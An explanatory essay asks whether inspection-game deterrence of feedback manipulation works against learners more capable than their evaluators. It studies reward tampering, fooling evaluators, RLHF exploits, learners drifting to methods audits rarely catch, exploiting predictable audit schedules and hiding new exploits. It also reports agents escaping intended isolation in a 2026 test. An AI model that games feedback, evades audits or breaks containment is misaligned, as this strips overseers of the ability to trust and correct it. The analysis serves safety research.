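# Whether game-theoretic deterrence of feedback manipulation scales to superhuman learners

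## What is feedback manipulation, and what would it mean to deter it?

Feedback manipulation occurs when a learning system raises the feedback it receives by influencing the evaluator, or what the evaluator sees, without doing the intended task any better. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the learner) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. For most tasks that people care about, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so developers rely on an evaluator to supply it, which can be a person, another model, or a person working with models. Developers train chatbots partly this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training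 pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, suggests a remedy. An evaluator who expects manipulation can examine some of the learner's work closely and penalise any manipulation it finds. This deters manipulation if the chance of detection and the size of the penalty together mean that the learner would not gain from it on average. Whether this still works once the learner is much more capable than the evaluator is a separate and harder question.

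### The second route to reward

Feedback becomes open to manipulation when the learner acts in the same world in which the evaluator forms its judgement. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, point out that if a system learns its goal from a human while already pursuing that goal, the human's feedback becomes one more thing to optimise. They give the example of a child who asks a parent what career to aim for and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 units of reward against 1 for medicine, so a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" does best to ask the mother. Nobody has lied, but the child has learned nothing from the answer, because choosing which parent to ask already determined the goal. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, take the general view that a learner's actions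 can influence any feedback mechanism.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, boil the problem down to a small grid. The learner walks around it and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each time step $t$ the learner receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}),$$

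where each of the two reward parameters $\Theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The intended setting is $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but the grid starts with a mistake in it: rocks pay and diamonds do not. A user occupies one tile, and a visit to that tile puts both parameters right. The user is the evaluator in miniature. The parameters have tiles too, and each parameter flips its sign when the learner steps on its tile.

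The designers rely on the learner not to bypass the user or step on the parameter tiles, but it gets more reward by doing either. A standard optimal learner, which simply maximises the reward it receives, sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, which has one diamond and two rocks, a learner that behaves as intended receives at most 1 per time step, whereas one that sets both parameters to $+1$ receives 2 for the diamond and a single rock. Because the rock parameter is mistakenly set to $+1$ at the start, the learner only has to step once on the diamond parameter's tile and then keep away from the user.

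Two causal paths therefore run from action to reward. In the first, the learner pushes a diamond into the goal area and the reward rises. In the second, the learner steps on a parameter tile, which changes the reward function so that the same arrangement of stones earns more reward. The user benefits only from the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say that a learner has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Greater capability mostly affects the first condition. A learner too weak to find the parameter tile, or work out what it does, gains nothing from the second path.

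Stepping on a parameter tile counts as manipulation because the designers treat those tiles as their reward function and meant the learner to leave them alone. The grid's mechanics do not mark the tiles as forbidden, and someone who saw only the movements could not tell manipulation from walking. An evaluator who wants to penalise manipulation must already have decided which moves count as manipulation.

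Everitt and colleagues also build a version in which the learner corrupts the reward function's input. Reward now depends on a camera that covers four tiles, and the learner can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It earns the most by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Feedback manipulation includes both versions. Everitt and colleagues reserve "feedback tampering" for influence over how a reward function is trained or updated, while *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback gaming" for cases where a chatbot manipulates or deceives users into approving of it.

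Exploiting a badly written reward rule without interfering with the evaluator is a different failure from feedback manipulation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) has examples of each. Çağatan and Zhao turned a suite of gridworld safety tests into text, gave them to language models, and compared the reward visible to the model with a hidden score for the intended task. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini exploited a badly written rule by stepping on and off a single arrow tile, collecting the same reward repeatedly without going round the course. In a tomato-watering task, where the learner can make dry plants look watered, the same model collected about 13.3 points of visible reward against 3.4 hidden ones, which looks much more like manipulation. The evidence is modest, because one of the four models showed no gap on the tomatoes, and the prompts never stated the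 goal, so some of the failure may be confusion. Still, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on other tasks from the suite.

RLHF has a version of the parameter tile built into it. Developers build the preference data from the model's own answers, and each comparison records which answer won but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in place of human annotators. Given pairs with similar content, it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because it preferred better answers, and those tended to mention "AI", the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality. Further training raised the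 share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues planted the correlation, so their result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often a learner would discover it unaided.

A model doesn't have to plot to manipulate feedback or to be deterred from it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of crime to a trained model and its auditor. It uses "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable. We can define deterrence the same way, so that a penalty deters manipulation if training with it makes manipulation less probable, whether or not the learner reasons about getting caught.

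### Outweighing the incentive or removing it

Suppose the user in the grid occasionally inspects the parameter tiles and imposes a heavy penalty if one has moved. The learner can still take the path through the tiles and gain from it if it escapes inspection, but it now risks the penalty. The penalty also has to reach the learner through a channel that the learner has not rewritten. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function cannot punish a learner once another function has replaced it, so a penalty that exists only in the original function does not deter the learner from replacing that function.

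A designer can instead ensure that the learner gains nothing from manipulation. In current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work, the learner scores its imagined futures with the reward function it has now, so changing that function later adds nothing to the score. If such a learner foresees that a changed function would redirect its later actions, it has an incentive to protect the present one, and in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. In uninfluenceable learning, the learner treats the intended reward function as a fact about the world that its actions cannot change, and feedback as evidence about that fact. If it trusts the user, it goes straight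 to the user's tile to find out what it should be doing. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gets a related result by separating the action the learner takes from the action on which it requests feedback. The result assumes that tampering affects all requests equally.

Everitt and colleagues claim that, with respect to reward tampering, their designs are "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability". They reason that if changing the reward function cannot raise the quantity the learner maximises, extra intelligence gives it no new reason to try. The claim assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the learner's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the current reward parameters. Some of the designs also need the reward function to carry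 no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues grant that many real settings will not fully meet these conditions. They add that uninfluenceable learning leaves the learner with an incentive to seek information, which it might do by forcefully interrogating the user. Their analysis also assumes that training produces a learner with the objective the designer specified, and they leave building practical, scalable algorithms to future work.

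So the guarantee is conditional, and may be hard to achieve in practice. It is the right standard of comparison because none of its stated assumptions concerns how clever the evaluator is relative to the learner. Deterrence does depend on this, since the evaluator has to catch manipulation. Everitt and colleagues are pessimistic about isolating or encrypting the reward process, another approach that leaves the incentive in place, because a sufficiently capable learner may find a way around most defences. Such a learner could also find a way around a system of inspections.

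Deterrence is still an option because it requires less redesign. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes two approaches. Developers can reward individual actions on their merits, so that influencing later feedback earns nothing, or they can keep rewarding outcomes while watching for and penalising sequences of actions that lead to tampering. A developer who already trains on outcomes can add the second approach to an existing system.

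### The vocabulary of the game

A tram without ticket barriers can introduce the terms. A ride costs €3, and a passenger caught without a ticket pays €60. If inspectors never come, riding free is the better choice. If everybody pays, the company would save money by not sending inspectors, but then riding free would become attractive again.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. In the standard definition, an equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). The tram company and its passengers can reach an equilibrium only with mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The company inspects one ride in twenty, which makes the expected fine equal to the fare, and passengers dodge the fare just often enough to make inspection worth its cost.

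Now suppose the company publishes an inspection rate of one ride in fifteen and binds itself to keep to it, even in months when every passenger pays. This is a commitment, a policy that one player fixes in advance and cannot change after the other has acted. Passengers who believe the company will buy tickets, because the expected fine is now €4. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of the verification textbook *Compliance Quantified*, covers games in which an inspector credibly announces a strategy beforehand.

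The fare, the fine and the inspections also have to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Mutual knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines it, is weaker. It requires only that each person knows the fact, whatever they believe about what the others know. If each passenger has privately heard of the fine but the company thinks nobody has, the passengers and the company are reasoning about different games.

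Turocy and von Stengel observe that analysts often assume the structure of the game is common knowledge, and that anyone who models a situation as a game must list the players' options explicitly. On the tram, the listed options are to pay or not to pay. A passenger who can forge tickets has an option missing from that list, and if the forgery is perfect, an inspector can't detect it. A passenger who can work out the inspectors' roster can ride free on days without inspections, regardless of the average inspection rate.

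For the purpose of deterrence, a learner is superhuman when it is better than its evaluator both at the task and at predicting the evaluator, even when the evaluator uses every tool it has, including other AI systems. The comparison is with that particular evaluator, not with people in general. Skill at the task alone is not enough, because a brilliant programmer who doesn't know which files the reviewers will open is still fairly easy to deter.

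The standard models of deterrence make three assumptions that are harder to justify for a superhuman learner. First, they assume that the evaluator knows what the learner can do, including every way it could manipulate feedback. Second, they assume that the evaluator can carry out roughly the same reasoning as the learner, so the learner cannot out-calculate the evaluator's choice of what to audit. Third, they assume that any departure from honest behaviour changes the probabilities of what the evaluator sees, so there is something to detect.

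## How does deterrence work when evaluator and learner are evenly matched?

The simplest account of deterrence treats the chance of punishment as a fixed fact. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings in $Y$, the courts convict with probability $p$, and the punishment costs the offender the equivalent of $F$ in money, the expected utility is

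$$p\,U(Y-F) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about averages, this reduces to a short condition: the offence doesn't pay when $pF$ exceeds $g$, the gain over the best lawful alternative. The tram company meets this condition when it inspects one ride in fifteen.

Becker notes that if deterrence were the only aim, an authority could push $p$ close to 1, set $F$ above the gain, and nearly eliminate offences. But police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money between people. With risk-neutral offenders, an authority can lower $p$, raise $F$ in proportion, and get the same number of offences for less money. The cheapest policy is then a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous punishment. Real offenders seem not to be risk-neutral. In the American crime data Becker cites, they responded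 more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which in his framework means they liked risk. A learner whose training maximises average reward is closer to the risk-neutral case, so in theory rare audits with heavy penalties should deter it as well as frequent audits with light ones.

Becker's offender takes $p$ as given, but an evaluator might audit only when auditing is worthwhile, which depends on how often the learner manipulates.

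### The inspection game

Agarwal and colleagues model the two decisions together as an inspection game. They call the learner the solver and the evaluator the auditor. For each output, the learner either works honestly or manipulates, and the evaluator either audits or doesn't. The learner gets the full reward unless an audit catches it manipulating, in which case the reward falls by the penalty spread, $S$. Manipulation also brings the learner a gain, $g$, whether or not it is audited. Agarwal and colleagues suppose that ordinary training leaves such a gain behind, for instance by favouring plausible answers over admissions of ignorance.

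The evaluator earns a catch reward $c$ for each manipulation it finds and loses $k$ on every audit. It loses a further $f$ when the audited output is honest. Agarwal and colleagues call $f$ a false-positive cost, although audits in this basic version always reach the right verdict, so the evaluator's only mistake is opening the audit.

Suppose the learner gets 1 for passing and $-1$ when caught, a spread of 2, and the gain from manipulation is 0.5. Let the catch reward be 1, the audit cost 0.2 and the false-positive cost 0.5. The payoffs are as follows, with the learner's first in each cell.

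| | Evaluator audits | Evaluator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Learner is honest | 1, −0.7 | 1, 0 |
| Learner manipulates | −0.5, 0.8 | 1.5, 0 |

If the learner is honest, the evaluator does better by 0.7 if it doesn't audit. If the evaluator doesn't audit, the learner does better by 0.5 if it manipulates. If the learner manipulates, the evaluator does better by 0.8 if it audits. If the evaluator always audits, the learner does better by 1.5 if it is honest. In every cell, one player does better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The same is true for any other numbers, as long as the gain is positive but smaller than the spread, the reward for catching manipulation exceeds the cost of an audit, and auditing honest work lowers the evaluator's payoff.

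That leaves mixed strategies. Let the evaluator audit with probability $a$ and the learner work honestly with probability $h$. The learner's advantage from honesty is $aS - g$, and the evaluator's advantage from auditing is $c - k - h(c+f)$. If either quantity differs from zero, that player has a single best choice and the cycle starts again. In equilibrium both must be zero, which gives

$$a^* = \frac{g}{S}, \qquad h^* = \frac{c-k}{c+f}.$$

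With the numbers above, the evaluator audits 25% of outputs and the learner is honest on 53% of them. So almost half of all outputs are manipulated, even though the players are evenly matched and each can work out what the other will do. The audits only lower the learner's expected payoff from manipulation to the same level as its payoff from honesty.

### The paradox of penalties

Punishing harder does not make the learner more honest in equilibrium. Doubling the spread $S$ to 4 cuts the audit rate from 25% to 12.5% but leaves the honesty rate at 53%, because $S$ does not appear in the formula for $h^*$. With fewer audits, the share of all outputs that the learner manipulates without being audited rises from 35% to 41%.

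Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result, now known as the paradox of penalties, for police and speeding drivers. Each player's mixed strategy must leave the other indifferent, so the evaluator's payoffs fix the learner's honesty rate and the learner's payoffs fix the audit rate. In the short run, a higher fine does reduce speeding. Patrols then catch fewer people, so the police cut back on patrols and speeding returns to its old level. Tsebelis argues that economists who expected otherwise had treated the police as something that doesn't react, like the weather. Bigger rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason.

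To make the learner more honest in this equilibrium, a developer has to change the evaluator's payoff from auditing. Raising the reward for catching manipulation from 1 to 2 raises honesty from 53% to 72%. Reducing the payoff the evaluator loses per audit from 0.2 to 0.05 raises it to 63%.

A more capable learner might gain more from manipulation. Under the formulas, raising the gain from 0.5 to 1 doubles the audit rate to 50% and again leaves the learner's rate of honesty unchanged. The evaluator can offset a larger gain by auditing more often, but only until the gain reaches the full spread of 2. At that point, the learner can manipulate every output, be audited every time, and still do no worse than if it had been honest.

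Support for the paradox is too mixed to treat it as a law of behaviour. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) objected that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) obtained it again in two other models, one where neither side has full information and one with more than two strategies. His original empirical support was thin, coming mainly from a 1978 review that could not confirm that penalties deter crime but did not show that they don't. In laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishment reduced inspection as predicted, but offenders responded to penalties more than they would in equilibrium. For AI training, then, the decline in auditing may be the more dependable part of the paradox.

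### An evaluator that cannot relax

The paradox holds only if the evaluator is free to cut back on monitoring. Tsebelis finds the same equilibrium even when police plan ahead and drivers only react. He reasons that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, speeding would stop, and they would then want to patrol less. If they had committed to the higher rate, they could not cut back, and speeding would stay at zero.

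In the numerical example, if the evaluator commits to auditing 26% of outputs, honesty is always the learner's better choice. A larger penalty now reduces the auditing needed, as common sense suggests. With the spread at 4, a committed rate of 13% is enough. But the evaluator would not choose either rate on its own, because it would be auditing only honest work. At the 26% rate it loses an average of 0.18 per output, when it could break even by never auditing. Someone who values honest output, such as the developer, therefore has to bind the evaluator to the audit rate or pay it to keep auditing.

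*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this kind of commitment for organisations such as benefits agencies, which fix in advance how often they will audit each type of claim. For an agency that commits in this way, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help, even under the pessimistic assumption that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

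In one of their examples, a person entitled to a payment of 1 can falsely claim 2, but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. Lying brings an expected $2 - 4a$, where $a$ is the audit rate, so honesty is the better choice once $a$ exceeds one in four. At exactly one in four the claimant is indifferent, and the pessimistic assumption is that everybody lies. The agency therefore has to audit slightly more often than that, but it could always lower any such rate a little and still deter lying, so no exact optimum exists.

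Agarwal and colleagues propose a partial substitute for a committed evaluator. The evaluator flags outputs it finds suspicious, and a separate judge reviews all of those plus a random share of the rest, chosen only after the evaluator has decided. The judge can then find manipulation that the evaluator missed, and the developer can penalise both the evaluator and the learner for it. If the evaluator never flagged anything, the random reviews alone would have to deter manipulation, and in the running example they would need to cover more than a quarter of all outputs. Some commitment remains necessary, because the developer must keep paying for these reviews even in months when they find nothing.

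### Audits that miss

So far every audit of a manipulated output has found the manipulation. If an audit succeeds only with probability $d$, the detection rate, the learner expects to lose $a\,d\,S$ by manipulating, and deterrence requires

$$a\,d\,S \ge g.$$

At exact equality the learner is merely indifferent, so in practice the left side needs a margin. With a gain of 0.5, an evaluator that can commit has to audit at least the following share of outputs:

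| Detection rate | Penalty spread 2 | Penalty spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | impossible | 62.5% |
| 10% | impossible | impossible |

At a spread of 2, universal auditing fails to deter manipulation once detection drops below 25%. More auditors of the same quality don't help, because the evaluator already examines everything. The evaluator has to get better at finding manipulation or penalise it more heavily.

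The full condition in Agarwal and colleagues' appendix is stricter in two ways. It replaces $d$ with the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, because a learner that risks punishment even when honest has less reason to be honest. It also allows for a learner that sometimes does the opposite of what it chose. If that happens a tenth of the time, the deterrent is weakened by a fifth.

An evaluator that hasn't committed gives up much earlier. In the appendix's version of the game, it pays $f$ whenever an audit comes back clean, including when the audit has missed something. Without false alarms or slips by the learner, the equilibrium honesty rate becomes

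$$h^* = 1 - \frac{f+k}{d\,(c+f)}.$$

With the earlier payoffs, the learner is honest 53% of the time if detection is perfect and 7% of the time if the detection rate is 50%. Below a detection rate of about 47%, auditing lowers the evaluator's payoff on average even if the learner manipulates every output, so the evaluator stops auditing and the learner never has reason to be honest. At detection rates between 25% and 47%, an evaluator bound to a high enough audit rate could deter the learner completely, but one that audits only when doing so raises its expected payoff would not deter it at all. A heavier penalty on the learner would not help the second evaluator, because its audits would still detect manipulation too rarely to be worthwhile.

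### A trial with two language models

Agarwal and colleagues tried their framework on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight coding model. One copy, the learner, writes a Python program or abstains. The other, the evaluator, sees the problem and the program, and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains. The benchmark's own tests determine whether the program is correct. Agarwal and colleagues call the offence a hallucination: the learner submits a wrong program instead of abstaining.

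They also specify how much the developer values each outcome. A correct program that the evaluator leaves alone is worth 1, a wrong one that it catches 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm $-0.3$, and a wrong program that it misses $-1$. These values need not match the rewards used in training. An automatic controller picks one of eight reward tables, trains first the learner and then the evaluator on it, and measures the resulting value on held-out problems. It does this for 80 rounds in total, favouring tables that have done well while still trying the others.

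The three main baselines were a learner trained alone with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, a pair trained on fixed rewards of 0 and 1, and a pair trained throughout on the controller's default table. On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts each, the adaptive method reduced the hallucination rate from 61.9% to 28.6%. The baselines finished between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the adaptive method's rate was 52% lower than that of the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of programming-contest tasks, the adaptive method's rate was 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for the pair with fixed rewards.

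Much of the improvement came from abstaining, which can be a trivial way to avoid errors. When Agarwal and colleagues gave the learner that trained alone a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of attempts and hallucinated on only 1%. The adaptive method's learner was more selective about which problems it skipped. When forced to answer the held-out problems it would have skipped, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% when forced to answer the whole set. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the pair with fixed 0-and-1 rewards, and it abstained so often that the developer's value was lower than for the original, untrained model.

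In the run on the default table, the evaluator was abstaining 99.7% of the time just past the halfway point. Under that table's rewards, a wrong program earned the learner $-1$ if caught and 0.1 if not, while abstaining also earned it 0.1. Without audits, an attempt could never do worse than an abstention, so the learner had no reason to abstain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the tension in their model, in which the evaluator gains less from inspecting as correct programs become more common. This is plausible, but about 60% of the held-out attempts were wrong even at the end, so the evaluator still had many errors to find. The rewards may also explain the collapse. The evaluator received no penalty for staying silent about a wrong program, but a penalty of 2 for an invalid test. An evaluator that was poor at writing tests would therefore have done best by staying silent,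 much as the equilibrium with weak detection predicts.

The trial doesn't show that heavier penalties deter. One of the eight tables raised the penalty for a caught error to 1.8, and another lowered it to 0.4. The controller's final estimate of the developer's value was slightly higher for the table with the lower penalty (0.278 against 0.263), but the difference is too small to interpret from a single run. Changing the rewards as the two models adapted appears to be what helped.

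These results are even weaker evidence about stronger learners. Each method had one training run, and in the main comparison the learner and the evaluator started as the same model. In a further run with a 3-billion-parameter evaluator, the developer's value reached 0.17, compared with 0 for blank answers. That is mildly encouraging, but the gap between the two models was small. The learner also had little to gain from fooling the evaluator. A wrong program that went undetected earned at most 0.35 in any of the eight tables, compared with 1 for a correct one. The learner could not influence the benchmark's tests, whereas in feedback manipulation the misled evaluator itself assigns the full reward.

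### Foresight and training

Penalties can make manipulation rarer because the learner foresees them, as Becker's offender does, or through training alone. For foresight to work, the learner must have beliefs about the audit rate, the detection rate and the penalty, and must care about what the penalty takes away. Becker says his theory assumes neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". A passenger with a rough idea of the fine and the number of inspectors, for example, will usually buy a ticket. Deterrence of this kind can work before the first offence, but it lasts only as long as the beliefs do. A learner that correctly concludes that audits have stopped has no further reason to be honest.

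Deterrence through training requires that the learner manipulate during training, that the evaluator catch it, and that the resulting change carry over to new situations. The learner doesn't need any beliefs about audits. When manipulation is rare, training has very few examples to penalize. If a learner manipulates 1% of its outputs and the evaluator audits 5%, even perfect audits yield an average of one penalty per 2,000 outputs. But the effect can outlast the auditing. When Agarwal and colleagues paired their final learner with the untrained evaluator, the developer's value was 0.18, not far below the 0.21 it reached with the final evaluator.

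Training can also appear to reduce manipulation while shifting the learner toward methods that audits rarely detect. Suppose a learner has two methods of manipulation, each worth a gain of 0.5, and the evaluator audits everything with a spread of 2. Audits detect the first method 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The expected penalties are 1.8 and 0.2, so training suppresses the first method and strengthens the second. The evaluator catches less and less manipulation, but the learner may be manipulating as much as before.

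Tsebelis argues that players don't need foresight to reach the equilibrium of the inspection game, since they would also reach it by switching to whatever has worked better so far. Later work casts doubt on this. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models inspectors and citizens who imitate more successful members of their own group, and finds sustained oscillations in large populations. In simulations of finite populations, one behaviour could take over entirely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their equilibrium does not generally attract learning systems. Training could therefore swing between heavy auditing and heavy manipulation instead of settling at 25% audits and 53% honesty.

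They use this instability in their own design. They aim for an honest learner and few audits, which isn't an equilibrium. But models that change gradually take time to drift away from that state, and the controller can adjust the rewards in the meantime. This works only if the learner is slow to exploit the low audit rate. A learner that recognised the opportunity and recalculated its best choice for each output could start manipulating at once.

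### Where the three assumptions enter

The condition $a\,d\,S \ge g$ has to hold for every method of manipulation available to the learner, each with its own gain and detection rate. An evaluator can check this only if it knows the methods. If it sets the spread at 2, expecting a gain of 0.5, and the learner finds a method with a gain of 3, the learner still benefits from manipulating even when the evaluator audits every output and detects every manipulation.

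The relevant audit rate $a$ is the learner's best estimate of the chance that a particular output will be audited. Suppose an evaluator with perfect detection audits 25% of outputs on average, but the learner can tell that half of them face a 5% chance and the other half a 45% chance. At a spread of 2, the expected penalties are 0.1 and 0.9. If manipulation gains the learner 0.5, it manipulates the first half but not the second, even though the average audit rate equals the equilibrium rate. Rough parity in reasoning lets the evaluator keep its choice of audits unpredictable.

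Finally, audits can detect manipulation only if it changes what they are likely to find. If a manipulated output looks exactly like an honest one, an audit is equally likely to flag either. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is then zero, so there is no deterrent at any audit rate or penalty.

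## Must the evaluator know everything the learner can do?

An evaluator can check that manipulation is unprofitable only for the methods it has thought of, just as the tram company sets its inspection rate without considering forged tickets. Game theorists usually avoid this difficulty by treating the list of possible actions as common knowledge. Each player predicts the other's move by working out the other's best option, so a player who is wrong about those options will make the wrong prediction. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that the standard way of modelling ignorance still assumes that the actions are common knowledge. This technique, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, represents uncertainty as a chance move at the start of the game. If the evaluator doesn't know whether manipulation gains the learner 0.5 or 1, chance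 picks one of the two with known probabilities. The evaluator can then choose the best audit rate given its uncertainty, but it must still be aware of every move that either player could make.

### What a missing move does

In an example from Halpern and Rêgo, player A can end the game at once, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or continue. If A continues, B chooses between a move that gives A 2 and B 3 and a move that gives A 0 and B 2. B prefers 3 to 2, so A should continue. But if A has never thought of B's better move, A expects to get 0 by continuing and so ends the game. Both players then get 1 instead of 2 for A and 3 for B, even though A reasoned correctly about the game as A saw it.

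A can go wrong even when both players know all the moves, because A's choice depends on what A believes B has noticed. Suppose A assigns probability $p$ to B having overlooked the better move. Continuing then gives A an expected payoff of $2(1-p)$, so A ends the game whenever $p$ is above one half.

In that example the missing move hurts both players, but in an inspection game it can help the learner. Suppose the learner in the earlier game, where the penalty spread is 2, has a new method that gains it 0.5, as much as the old one. Audits would detect this method if the evaluator knew what to look for, but at present they always miss it. The learner gets 1.5 from each output when it uses the new method and 1 when it works honestly, so it uses the method on every output. The evaluator still assumes the learner has only two options, so it audits 25% of outputs and expects to catch manipulation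 in 47% of those audits, but it catches none.

Telling the evaluator about the method would solve this problem, but it would not help against manipulation the evaluator already knows about that leaves no evidence for an audit to find.

### Hidden, unconceived and suspected actions

A ticket inspector may not know whether a particular passenger has paid. Economists call this moral hazard, and deterrence is designed for it, since the inspector knows what the passenger might have done. An inspector who has never thought of forged tickets is worse off. She has no estimate of how likely forgery is, not even a low one, so calculating the inspection rate more carefully won't protect her. If she suspects that passengers have some trick she hasn't thought of, she can't look for it directly, but she can take precautions, such as comparing ticket revenue with the number of people on board.

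Economists have built several models of actions that players have not thought of, including one by Yossi Feinberg and another by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper. Halpern and Rêgo's version replaces the single game with a collection that contains the actual game and every game that some player might take to be the actual one. Players can become aware of more moves during play but cannot lose awareness of any. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response within the game that the player believes it is playing. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium.

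This doesn't help the evaluator much, because an equilibrium need not deter manipulation. In the example with the new method, the evaluator audits 25% of outputs, believing that the learner is honest on 53% of them, but the learner manipulates every output. This is still an equilibrium because each does the best it can in the game it believes it is playing.

Such an equilibrium may not last. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) points out that games with unawareness may have no equilibrium that players could reach through learning, because play can reveal actions they hadn't conceived of. An equilibrium can last only if the players' view of the game is stable as well as their behavior. If the evaluator expects to catch manipulation in 47 of 100 audits and catches none, it should notice that something is wrong. But it can explain the clean audits by supposing that training has made the learner honest,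 without thinking of a new method of manipulation. It then cuts back on auditing to save money, and any audits it still carries out seem to confirm that the learner is honest, even though deterrence has failed.

If someone discovers the method, the evaluator can add it to the list and recalculate, but the learner may then find another. A learner that finds new methods faster than the evaluator discovers them will usually have at least one that isn't on the list.

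The learner's beliefs also matter. *Quantum Penny Flip game with unawareness* (2018) sets out a notation with a separate game for each player's view, for each player's view of the other's view (including the learner's view of the evaluator's view), and so on. Suppose the evaluator has committed to auditing 26% of outputs and has never thought of the learner's new method, but the learner wrongly believes that audits would catch it. The learner expects to lose 0.52 by using the method and to gain only 0.5, so it stays honest. This accidental deterrence is less likely with a learner that can accurately judge what the evaluator knows. It doesn't apply to a learner that training shapes without foresight, because the rewards in training depend on what audits actually catch.

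Halpern and Rêgo also model a player who suspects that the other has an unknown move. The player adds a "virtual move" to its own model of the game, a placeholder followed by whatever payoffs it expects. They compare this to a chess program, which looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the resulting position. The virtual move can change the player's behaviour even if no real move corresponds to it. In their example, a country that suspects its enemy of having an unknown technology may become more willing to make peace.

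An evaluator could likewise include an unknown method in its calculations by guessing the method's gain and detection rate. If it guessed a gain of 1 and a detection rate of 25%, and audited every output, it would need a penalty spread of more than 4. Raising the spread further protects against larger gains than it guessed, but not against a method that audits can't tell from honest work. Larger penalties also make false alarms more harmful. With a spread of 30 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, honest work that would otherwise earn 1 earns an average of 0.4, and the learner may prefer not to answer.

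During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the general danger but not the options the agents took. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

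### Rules for cases that nobody listed

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract that leaves cases out. Contracting parties fail to foresee some circumstances, decide that others aren't worth the cost of drafting, and omit others because a court couldn't verify them. Reward designers leave gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

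Some gaps in contracts also persist because one side benefits from them. A party that knows about a case the contract doesn't cover may keep quiet, since mentioning it would lead to worse terms for that party. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced AI system might similarly withhold information if it predicted that people would use it to rewrite the system's reward. For the same reason, a learner that finds a new way to manipulate feedback has no incentive to report it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call systems that could manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards "strongly strategic", and in 2018 they described their ideas about them as speculative.

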